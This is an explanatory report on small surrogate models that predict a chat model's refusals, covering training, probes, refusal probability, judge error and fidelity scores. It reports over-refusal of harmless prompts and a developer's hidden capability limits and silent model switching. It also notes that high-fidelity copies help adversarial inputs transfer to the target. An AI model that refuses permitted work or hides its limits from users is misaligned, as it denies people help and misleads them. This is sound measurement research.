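# How faithfully small surrogate models reproduce a large model's refusal boundary

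## What a surrogate for refusals is and why anyone builds one

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse some requests. A surrogate for refusals is a smaller model trained on the behaviour of one chat model, the target, to predict which prompts the target will refuse. The target is usually large, expensive to query and impossible for outsiders to inspect, whereas the surrogate costs little to run and its owner can inspect it. The surrogate's usefulness depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely its decisions match the target's, including the target's mistakes. The hardest prompts to predict lie near the refusal boundary, where the target is about as likely to refuse as to answer.

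### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers add refusals late in training, usually starting from written rules. In its published specification, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to follow instructions except in certain categories, where they should refuse or give a partial, safe answer. According to *SpecEval* (2025), Anthropic trains its Claude models using a "constitution" of behavioural principles.

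*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains how OpenAI trains a model to follow such rules. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developers add the relevant rules to a prompt, have a reasoning model write its reasoning and an answer, and discard the unsafe answers. They then remove the rules and train the new model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to follow rules that are no longer in its input. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and receives a numerical reward for each. In the older method, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little.

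This kind of training produces refusals that depend on wording as well as content. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one phrased slightly more suspiciously. GPT-5's training also allows the model to give general guidance while leaving out the operational detail. Whoever trains a surrogate has to decide whether such a reply counts as a refusal. A judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, does this by labeling each reply as a refusal or an answer.

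Some refusals do not come from the chat model. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* lists three routes: the model writes a refusal itself, a separate classifier cuts off the reply as it streams, or a check on the input returns an error code. Anyone building a surrogate therefore has to choose whether the target is the model alone or the whole service around it. Outsiders probably measure the service more often than they realise. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent biology research prompts to 19 models and found that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. They interpret this as a sign that the refusals came from a few standard templates somewhere along the access path, with little case-by-case reasoning by the model.

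Outsiders can rarely check that kind of guess, because they see only replies. Companies keep their models' internals private because training is expensive and a copy of a model helps anyone who wants to attack it. According to *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), the programming interfaces of most widely used models expose, at best, the log-probabilities of a few likely next tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds its text). The interfaces for the Claude and GPT-5 families expose no log-probabilities.

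A reply may not show which model wrote it or what limits applied. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers screened every prompt first, and in the company's own apps a weaker model answered the ones they flagged. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* recounts that the company's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had replied. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on further limits that users could not see. The company backed away from these after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

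### Three kinds of surrogate

The simplest surrogate is a classifier that sees only the prompt. Reuter and Schulze (2023) built an early one for ChatGPT in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. They sent ChatGPT a mixture of offensive and benign prompts and labelled 1,706 of the exchanges by hand. They used those labels to train a judge, a model that recognises refusals in ChatGPT's replies, and used it to label the replies to 10,000 more questions from Quora. They then trained the surrogate to predict refusals from the questions alone. After training, this kind of surrogate works without further access to the target model.

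A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained a linear classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1-8B, an open model, to predict what the model would eventually do. They took the activations at the last token of the prompt, from the 18th of the model's 32 layers. Often fewer than a thousand training examples were enough. The drawback is that whoever uses a probe needs access to the target model and must run it on each new prompt, at least as far as the layer that the probe reads.

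The remaining option is a smaller chat model trained on prompts and the target's full answers to imitate the target's replies. Because it produces text, a judge must label each reply to turn it into a prediction. The text can also show *how* the target might decline, for instance with a flat apology or a safer version of what the user wanted. However, the model mostly learns how to write answers, and learns when to refuse only as a by-product.

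| Surrogate | What it reads | What its builder needs from the target | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier | The prompt | Labelled replies to the training prompts | A label or a probability of refusal |
| Probe | The target's activations on the prompt | Access to internals, in training and in every later use | A label or a probability, before any reply exists |
| Smaller chat model | The prompt | Full replies to the training prompts | A reply, which a judge then labels |

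An outside auditor can study a closed model with a prompt classifier or a chat model trained to imitate it, but only the developer can fit a probe. Even the developer's probe can miss refusals made by a separate filter, because the filter's decision happens outside the activations that the probe reads.

### Predicting refusal and judging harm

A surrogate is easy to confuse with a content-safety classifier because both may be small models that read a prompt and return one of two labels. The classifier is judged by how well it identifies what should be blocked under some policy, while a surrogate is judged by how well it predicts the target's decisions, including the bad ones. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for surrogates in general, fidelity to the target's predictions from accuracy against real outcomes.

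In one of Reuter and Schulze's examples, a Quora user asked how destructive a bomb would be if it used all the uranium in the world. Quora's dataset classed the question as sincere, and the question gives no help to anyone who wants to build a weapon, but ChatGPT refused it with a short lecture on peace. A good content-safety classifier should let this question through, while a good surrogate for that version of ChatGPT should predict a refusal. A surrogate that predicted an answer would be more accurate about whether the question is safe, but less faithful to ChatGPT's behavior.

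A content-safety classifier and a surrogate can also disagree when a prompt is harmful but the model answers it. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 control prompts that asked for help optimising something harmful, with no defensive or medical framing, so any well-aligned model ought to refuse them. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused in only one of 75 trials. A content-safety classifier should flag all 15 prompts, but a faithful surrogate for Mistral Large 3 should predict that the model will answer nearly every time. On the benchmark's 141 main prompts, refusal rates ran from under 1% for some models to about 95% for others. A prompt is equally harmful whichever model receives it, so no single set of harm labels could have predicted all of those rates.

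When the target includes a content-safety classifier, a surrogate can go out of date because the developer changes the classifier's rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company writes rules that separate permitted from restricted content, produces training data from them, and trains a small model on the data. At launch, Anthropic deliberately set this classifier to block almost all biology queries, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, and in its own tests the number of biology queries that the system diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. A surrogate that was trained on the service in June and counted each diversion as a refusal would then have been out of date, even though questions about lab results and symptoms were no more or less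 dangerous than before.

### What people use surrogates for, and which errors hurt

The most obvious use of a surrogate is to screen prompts with less work than testing the target directly. Direct testing takes many runs, partly because a target may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found at least one such change of decision on 32% of 876 harmful prompts, across 20 combinations of random seed and sampling settings. Weidener and colleagues therefore ran each of their benchmark's 141 prompts five times on each model, which left them with more than 13,000 replies to judge.

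Suppose an evaluator has a million harmless prompts and wants to find the ones that a target model wrongly refuses, and that the true share is 1%, or 10,000 prompts. A surrogate that catches 80% of these refusals and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other prompts would flag 57,500. The evaluator sends only those to the target, under 6% of the original set. Each false alarm uses up one or a few queries, but the evaluator never finds the 2,000 refusals that the surrogate missed. Missed refusals are therefore the more serious error in a search for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. In a search for harmful prompts that the target answers, false alarms are more serious, because the evaluator sets aside the prompts that the surrogate predicts the target will refuse.

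Audits of closed models look for patterns, such as whether a model treats requests about one group differently from requests about another. Reuter and Schulze give the example of ChatGPT telling a joke about men but declining to tell one about women, and *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) studies this kind of unevenness. A surrogate lets an auditor try thousands of variations of a request and see which words make a predicted refusal more likely. If the surrogate's error rate is the same for every group, its errors mostly make differences between groups harder to see. Errors concentrated in one group are much worse, because they can make the target look biased when it isn't or hide a bias it has.

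Reuter and Schulze found that the word "trump" and the plural names of demographic groups were among their classifier's strongest predictors of refusal, but they could not tell whether ChatGPT avoided controversial figures or whether such figures attract questions that it would refuse anyway. An auditor who infers a model's policy from a surrogate's weights may therefore mistake patterns in what Quora users ask for the policy itself. Chlenski and colleagues found a more general reason for caution in classification tasks that did not involve refusals, where models that gave the same answer often differed in which parts of the prompt had led to it.

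A surrogate can also predict a refusal before the target has written anything, which matters most in automated work. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of a multi-step protein-design pipeline ends the run, so an operator would want advance warning to send that step to another model. A missed refusal wastes all the work up to that point, while a false alarm only sends a step to another model unnecessarily. Ashok and May tested their probes as early-warning systems. The probe makes a prediction only when its confidence passes a threshold, which they set on held-out data so that at least 90% of the predictions above it are right. Otherwise the target runs as usual. On WildJailbreak, a collection of malicious and benign prompts, the probe made predictions for 83% of cases and agreed with the model on more than 90% of them. On one set of answerable and unanswerable questions,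 it made predictions for only about 15%. The WildJailbreak result makes the method look a little better than it is, because the experimenters had told the model in its prompt to refuse malicious requests, and refusals on instruction may be easier to predict than refusals learned in training.

Wrongly predicting a refusal becomes the worse error if an operator relies on the target to refuse harmful requests and skips other checks whenever the surrogate predicts a refusal. When that prediction is wrong, a harmful request reaches the target without those checks, and the target answers it.

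The remaining use is tracking changes between versions of a model. Reuter and Schulze suggested training a classifier on each successive snapshot of ChatGPT and comparing which words predict refusal, to follow OpenAI's alignment work from outside. Refusal behavior does change between versions. Weidener and colleagues tested three versions of Claude Opus directly, without surrogates, and subtracted each one's refusal rate on benign prompts from its rate on prompts about dangerous agents and toxins. This gap was 65% smaller in version 4.7 than before, with no improvement in catching the risky prompts. When surrogates stand in for the versions, errors that both surrogates make largely cancel out, but an error that only the old one makes looks just like a change of policy.

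### Where the evidence comes from

Few researchers have studied surrogates for refusals directly, so much of the evidence comes from three related lines of work. One is distillation, in which a student model is trained on the outputs of a teacher model, usually to get similar performance at lower cost. Distillation experiments provide evidence about how closely a small model can match a large one, and whether it also learns the large model's refusals.

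Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries, often against the owner's wishes. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguished copies that do the task well from copies that reproduce the original's errors, and argued that training on a model's answers is an inherently limited way to make a perfect copy.

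An input altered to change one model's decision transfers if it also changes another model's. According to Jagielski and colleagues, the higher a copy's fidelity to the original, the more often altered inputs that change the copy's decision transfer to the original.

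## Refusal as a probability, and the highest agreement a surrogate can reach

A chat model's decisions vary from run to run because it chooses each token of its reply partly at random. The refusal probability of a prompt x, written p(x), is the share of repeated runs in which the target refuses it under fixed settings. Those settings include the model version, any standing instructions from the operator, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the token it rates most likely, while at temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to the probabilities it computes.

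The refusal boundary is the set of prompts at which p(x), the target's probability of refusing prompt x, crosses one half. The target refuses a borderline prompt in some runs and answers it in others. Such a prompt can lie some way from the boundary, because at p(x) = 0.9 the target still answers one run in ten.

### Estimating the refusal probability

The direct way to estimate p(x) is to run the prompt many times and count refusals. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats each run as a Bernoulli trial, a coin toss with an unknown bias. Broadwater counts safety failures, but the same arithmetic works for refusals. With n runs, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), which at p = 0.5 is 22 percentage points for five runs and 5 points for a hundred. Small samples can also make a borderline prompt look settled.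 If p is 0.9, five runs will all end in refusal 59% of the time. Broadwater warns that runs on a live service may not be fully independent, because they can share conditions on the server, which would make the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives.

A researcher with access to the target's token probabilities can estimate the probability of refusal without repeated runs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes adding up the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed list of refusal openings, such as "I cannot fulfill this request". The sum leaves out refusals that begin differently. The list also includes "No,", which can also begin a direct answer to a yes-or-no question.

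A model's overall refusal rate does not determine p(x). In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) sent 631 requests for toxin-like protein sequences to 32 models, once per model, and GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of them. It may refuse the same 42% of prompts every time, or it may refuse each prompt on about 42% of runs. In the first case, a surrogate could match every decision. In the second, a surrogate could do no better than always predict that GPT-5.2 will answer, which would be right on about 58% of runs.

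### The agreement ceiling

The same reasoning gives a ceiling on agreement with any target. Suppose a surrogate receives only the prompt and returns one label. If it predicts a refusal, it agrees with a single run of the target with probability p(x), and if it predicts an answer, with probability 1 − p(x). Predicting the more likely outcome therefore gives the highest expected agreement on that prompt, max(p(x), 1 − p(x)). The average of this value over the test prompts is the highest expected agreement for any such surrogate, however large or well trained it is.

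A natural comparison for a surrogate's agreement with the target is how often the target agrees with itself. If the target refuses a prompt with probability p, two independent runs both refuse with probability p² and both answer with probability (1−p)². The target's rate of agreement with itself is therefore the average of p² + (1−p)² over the prompts.

Take a test set in which 90% of prompts have a p of 0.01 or 0.99 and the other 10% have a p of 0.5:

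- The best surrogate agrees with one run at a rate of 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 94.1%.
- Two runs of the target agree at a rate of 0.9 × (0.99² + 0.01²) + 0.1 × 0.5 = 93.2%.

A surrogate that always predicts the likelier outcome can agree with the target more often than the target agrees with itself, because a second run of the target sometimes produces the less likely outcome. The gap on a prompt is (1−m)(2m−1), where m is the larger of p and 1−p. It is never negative and is zero only when p is 0, ½ or 1. A smaller chat model that copied the target perfectly, including its randomness, would therefore score 93.2% if run once per prompt, slightly less than a good classifier. Taking the majority of many replies from the copy would raise its score to 94.1%.

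Borderline prompts make up a tenth of the example but account for 5 of the 5.9 points between the ceiling and 100%. If they made up half of the test set, the ceiling would fall to 74.5%. A surrogate that scores 74% on that test set may therefore have less room to improve than one that scores 94% on prompts the target almost always treats the same way.

An evaluator can remove most of this limit on agreement by running the target many times on each prompt and comparing the surrogate with the majority label. A perfect surrogate then scores close to 100%, but the evaluator has to pay for the extra runs. The score now measures how well the surrogate locates the refusal boundary, and even a surrogate that locates it perfectly will often be wrong about a single reply to a borderline prompt.

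### How often real models change their decision

The most detailed measurements come from Erik Larsen's *The Instability of Safety*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request under 20 settings, which combined four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five random seeds, for a total of 70,080 replies. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the settings.

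| Model | Prompts changing label at temperature 0 (5 runs) | At temperature 1.0 (5 runs) | Across all 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Replies can vary even at temperature 0, where the model is supposed to take the most likely token every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation mainly to the load on the server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which depends on what other users are doing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of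 the reply may then differ too. In Larsen's data, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies at temperature 0 for 73% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 18%.

Qwen 2.5 7B wrote the same reply five times for 154 prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels to the replies for nine of them. At least nine of the model's 81 label changes at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge alone.

The most useful result for someone building a surrogate is how often a single run matches the majority label. Larsen measured this for Llama 3.1 8B with a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B. At temperature 0, one run matched the majority of five on 98.7% of prompts. The figure fell to 95.1% at temperature 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. With all temperatures pooled, one run matched the majority of 20 on 92.5% of prompts, three runs on 95.1% and ten on 97.8%. These percentages are slightly too high because the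 runs being tested also count towards the majority.

Larsen also reports the average share of runs that fall under each prompt's most common label, which estimates the agreement ceiling. Across the four models, it was 94.6% with three labels, 96.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and 97.6% when they counted as refusals. These estimates are also slightly high, because even with 20 runs, a prompt whose true p is 0.5 shows an average majority of about 59%.

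The results are a limited guide to other targets. Pooling the temperatures mixes four different refusal probabilities, while a service normally runs at one setting. The chance of seeing at least one change also grows with the number of runs, so the last column of the table is not comparable with the other two. The prompts include no harmless requests, so the results don't show how stable over-refusal is. Larsen notes that larger or closed models may behave differently.

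Instability also varied widely by topic. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 80% of its runs shared a label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. A simple classifier using only surface features, such as word length and the number of sensitive terms, ranked an unstable prompt above a stable one about 73% of the time. A surrogate might therefore learn something about which prompts produce inconsistent behavior in the target, as well as what the target usually does.

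### Models that reason before they reply

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before the reply, which adds a second source of randomness to whether they refuse. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, they sampled five chains of thought from the model, and then five replies from each chain. They scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full, specific compliance), and compared the spread of scores across all of a prompt's replies with the spread among replies that shared a chain.

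Holding the chain fixed reduced the spread in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation among replies from the same chain was 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the chain was generated.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked at prompts for which the choice of chain clearly decided the outcome. In a small Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence was often enough to decide it. On one request about identity theft, the model almost always complied when its reasoning began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", but refused in all 15 runs when it began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually as it reasoned. Because the researchers chose these prompts for their sensitivity to the chain, the result does not show how common such cases are.

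A reasoning model's refusal probability is well defined as an average over the chains of thought it might write. But a prompt classifier and a probe that reads the last token of the prompt both make their predictions without seeing the chain. If half of the possible chains lead to certain refusal and half to a certain answer, a surrogate that reads only the prompt will agree with 50% of runs on average. A surrogate that also reads the chain could reach 100%, but the target model would have to generate its reasoning first, which would use much of the compute the surrogate was meant to save.

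### Errors by the judge

Judges also make mistakes when they label replies. The simplest judge is a program that searches each reply for phrases such as "I cannot". According to *CompOrca* (2026), most work on refusals uses the thirteen phrases that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) argues that string matching is easier to reproduce than a judgement from a proprietary model, and cites earlier work in which the method's labels were close to human labels on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar.

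In a direct comparison on XSTest, a trained model agreed with human labels more often than string matching did. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, had three people label replies to the benchmark's 450 prompts. On the 401 replies where all three agreed, string matching gave the same label 90.0% of the time, and WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals among other things, did so 96.3% of the time. On the full set, WildGuard's agreement with the majority label dropped to 89.5%. The replies that divided the annotators included requests for clarification and statements of a limitation followed by some help.

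Phrase lists also go out of date. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. A list that relies on "I'm sorry" would now miss most refusals from those companies' models. But across the 16 models in the study, 90% of refusals still rejected the request explicitly, so a list with enough variants of "I can't" and "I won't" should catch many of them.

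Model judges are more reliable on new wording, but they disagree about what counts as a refusal. Larsen's two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of the 35,005 replies they both assessed. In the most common disagreement, with 1,580 cases, Llama 3.1 70B labelled a reply a refusal and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled it partial. The choice of judge affects the main result. On the same replies from Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of prompts changed label under the first judge and 27.3% under the second.

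In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found that their two judges agreed more closely on how often a model refused than on how often it complied harmfully. The judges put Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on one benchmark's benign prompts at 8.61% and 8.71%, but their estimates of the same model's harmful compliance were 0.11% and 1.12%, a tenfold difference. The disagreements clustered on replies with disclaimers or indirect help. This is fairly good news for surrogates, which only have to predict whether the target refuses, not whether its answer is harmful.

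Even a small error rate in the judge lowers measured agreement. Suppose a surrogate truly agrees with the target on a share *a* of replies, and the judge mislabels refusals and answers at the same rate *e*, independently of the surrogate's mistakes. The measured agreement is then *a*(1−*e*) + (1−*a*)*e*, because a wrong label turns a match into a mismatch or, less often, a mismatch into a match. With a true agreement of 95% and a judge error of 4%, the measured agreement is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 91.4%. The same judge would lower the 94.1% ceiling in the earlier example to 90.6%, so a perfect surrogate would appear to be wrong almost one time in ten.

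Real judges can err more often in one direction than the other. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the consensus of two model judges with a human reader's labels on 89 replies, chosen mostly because they were hard to label. They agreed on 81, and in seven of the eight disagreements the judges labelled the reply a refusal while the human labelled it compliance. A surrogate trained on labels like these can learn the judges' bias along with the target's behaviour. If the evaluator then tests it with the same judge, the shared errors count as agreement, and the surrogate looks more faithful than it is. Evaluators can guard against this by checking a sample of the test labels by hand.

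### Partial refusals and safe completions

Many of the hard cases for a judge are replies that help with part of a request. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, two annotators agreed on about 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals. *CompOrca* reports a similar difficulty in a training dataset of about 4.2 million replies, each of which received five votes from model judges. The votes were split on 4.0% of replies, about three times the 1.3% that were unanimously judged non-compliant.

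Written rules make the labels more consistent, but different researchers write different rules. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it stays on a harmful topic but leaves out the actionable details. It puts requests for clarification on harmless prompts in a separate "ambiguous" class. Li and colleagues call a reply partial compliance if it delivers a recognisable part of what the user wanted. They classed 4% of replies to harmful prompts as partial, and found that 39% of the refusals went on to provide a safer alternative. The choice of rule changes how stable a target seems. When Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, 17.8% of prompts changed label, compared with 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

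OpenAI now trains its models to give more of these in-between replies. According to Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5 learns to choose between a direct answer, general guidance (a "safe-completion") and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. A reply can mix these types. Given the pyrotechnics question that o3 had answered in full, GPT-5 opens with "Sorry" and declines to give the figures, then recommends safety standards and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers. This reply would count as a refusal under a phrase list or a judge that checks whether the user got the figures, but it might not under a judge that checks whether the user got any help.

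To test the new training, Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether their safety training aimed at refusals or at safe completions. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and collected four replies to each. They graded helpfulness from 1 (which includes a bare refusal) to 4 (a full answer) and counted only safe replies. On malicious prompts, the model trained for safe completions scored more than one point higher. A surrogate with two labels could miss this change entirely if its judge labeled both bare refusals and refusals with useful alternatives as "refusal".

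In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI grades replies on whether they are "not_unsafe". A flat refusal and a safe partial answer can both pass, so the published safety scores don't distinguish between them. Anyone building a surrogate for such a model must label the replies independently. A third label for partial answers would preserve the distinction, but human annotators agree least on that label, so the surrogate would have to learn it from the noisiest part of the data.

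## How agreement with the target is measured

After a judge labels the target's replies, an evaluator can compare those labels with the surrogate's predictions. The simplest score is the share of prompts on which the two match. That share can be high even for a surrogate that has learned nothing about the target, so evaluators also need other scores and controls.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

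Jagielski and colleagues turned the distinction between accuracy and fidelity into exact goals for someone copying a classifier, and added a stricter third goal. If T(x) is the target's decision on a prompt x, S(x) the surrogate's prediction and y(x) the correct label, the goals are:

- **Accuracy:** the probability that S(x) = y(x), for prompts drawn from the task.
- **Fidelity:** the probability that S(x) = T(x), for prompts drawn from a chosen distribution.
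- **Functional equivalence:** S(x) = T(x) for every possible x.

Accuracy and fidelity conflict when the target makes mistakes, such as ChatGPT's refusal of the uranium question. With only two labels, a perfectly accurate surrogate agrees with the target on exactly the prompts the target classifies correctly, so its fidelity equals the target's accuracy.

Even a perfect judge of harm can have very low agreement with the target model. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 1,100 prompts that look dangerous but that human annotators judged safe to answer in a suitable context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 58% of them. A perfect judge of harm would predict that Claude answers every prompt, and would therefore be right on only 42% of them.

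A fidelity score applies only to the kind of input it was measured on. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing-image classifier. The copies matched the original on 93.4% of ordinary test images, but on only 67.1% of images altered to fool the original and 60.2% of random-noise images.

Functional equivalence would remove this dependence, but nobody can achieve it for a chat model. In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), Foerster, Mullins and colleagues improved a method that works out a network's weights from its answers, and recovered a network with 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes. The method needs the network's raw numerical outputs, and chat models have billions of parameters. Jagielski and colleagues showed that checking whether two networks always agree is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are available, so no efficient general method is known.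 Evaluators therefore measure fidelity on a sample of prompts.

### Scores for yes-or-no predictions

Suppose an evaluator tests a surrogate on 1,000 prompts, of which the target refuses 100. The surrogate predicts 80 refusals and gets 60 of them right.

| | Target refuses | Target answers |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts a refusal | 60 (hits, h) | 20 (false alarms, f) |
| Surrogate predicts an answer | 40 (misses, m) | 880 (correct rejections, r) |

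The next table gives the usual scores for this surrogate and for one that never predicts a refusal. In the formulas, n is the number of prompts, H = h/(h+m) is the hit rate, and FA = f/(f+r) is the false-alarm rate.

| Score | Formula | This surrogate | Never predicts refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (h + r)/n | 94% | 90% |
| Precision | h/(h + f) | 75% | undefined |
| Recall | h/(h + m) | 60% | 0% |
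| F1 | 2h/(2h + f + m) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e) | 0.63 | 0 |
| d′ | z(H) − z(FA) | 2.3 | undefined |
| Criterion c | −½[z(H) + z(FA)] | 0.88 | undefined |

The useful surrogate scores only four points higher than the useless one on raw agreement. Raw agreement also weights misses and false alarms equally, although one is usually worse than the other.

Precision is the share of the surrogate's predicted refusals that are correct, and recall is the share of the target's refusals that the surrogate predicts. Either is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A surrogate that predicts a refusal for every prompt has a recall of 100%, and one that predicts a refusal only for the most blatant request can have a precision of 100%.

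F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it depends on which outcome the evaluator treats as the one to detect. When that outcome is refusal, F1 ignores the 880 prompts that both models answered. The surrogate's F1 is 0.67 for refusals but 0.97 for answers, so an F1 score means little unless the evaluator says which outcome it refers to.

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance. The observed agreement p_o is 0.94. If the surrogate had assigned its 80 predicted refusals at random, the expected agreement p_e would be 0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.836. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.836)/(1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.63, which means the surrogate achieves 63% of the possible improvement over chance.

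Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa using a model that copies another's decision on some share of cases and guesses at random on the rest. Kappa equals the share copied when both models choose each label at the same overall rate. In the example the rates differ (8% against 10%), so kappa also depends on the mismatch. By Klein and colleagues' formula, the surrogate behaves like one that copies the target on 58% of prompts and guesses on the others.

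Most of these scores change with the mix of prompts, even when the surrogate stays the same. The next table varies only the share of the 1,000 prompts that the target refuses, and holds the hit rate at 60% and the false-alarm rate at 2.2%.

| Target refuses | Agreement | Precision | F1 | Kappa | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.4% | 21% | 0.32 | 0.31 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 94.0% | 75% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 2.3 |
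| 50% | 78.9% | 96% | 0.74 | 0.58 | 2.3 |

When refusals are rare, agreement is highest and kappa is lowest. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* discusses this pattern as a paradox of kappa that appears when one outcome is much more common than the other. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* compares kappa with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no decisions. The choice between them hardly matters in the 1,000-prompt example, where the Matthews coefficient is 0.64, close to kappa.

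Klein and colleagues recommend a test set on which the reference model refuses half the prompts, because kappa then equals the share of copied decisions regardless of the other model's refusal rate. In the last row, kappa is indeed 0.58. But precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision in use. If a surrogate with 96% precision on that set is run on traffic of which the target refuses 1%, about four in five of its predicted refusals will be wrong.

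### Separating skill from bias

The measures d′ (pronounced "d-prime") and c come from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that the surrogate gives each prompt an internal score and predicts a refusal when the score passes a threshold. It also assumes that the scores of prompts the target refuses and the scores of prompts it answers form two bell curves of equal width. d′ is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, and the criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the centres to the threshold.

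The function z in the formulas converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. For the surrogate in the example, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.022) is −2.01, which gives a d′ of 2.26. The criterion is +0.88, and a positive value means the surrogate is biased against predicting refusals.

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, used these scores to measure how well chat models predict their own refusals. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the request in a fresh conversation. The test used 300 requests, each worded three ways. Gondil uses "accuracy" for the share of predictions that matched the model's actual behaviour, which this report calls fidelity.

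Llama 3.1 405B had a higher d′ than GPT-5.2 (3.29 against 2.40), but its predictions were correct less often (80.0% against 88.9%). Its criterion was −0.86, so it predicted far too many refusals. Under the equal-width assumption, the same d′ with a neutral threshold would give about 95% agreement. A surrogate with this bias needs a different threshold, and more training data might not help much.

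A d′ score also depends on what the researcher treats as the signal. Gondil treated an actual refusal as the signal. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas but treats unsafe requests as the signal, so its d′ measures a form of accuracy, namely how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. If the target model has a low d′ of this kind, a faithful surrogate should too.

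The two bell curves may have different widths, in which case d′ changes as the threshold moves. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends fitting curves whose widths can differ. It also compares the method with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. AUROC doesn't require the scores to follow bell curves, but two surrogates with the same AUROC can have very different thresholds.

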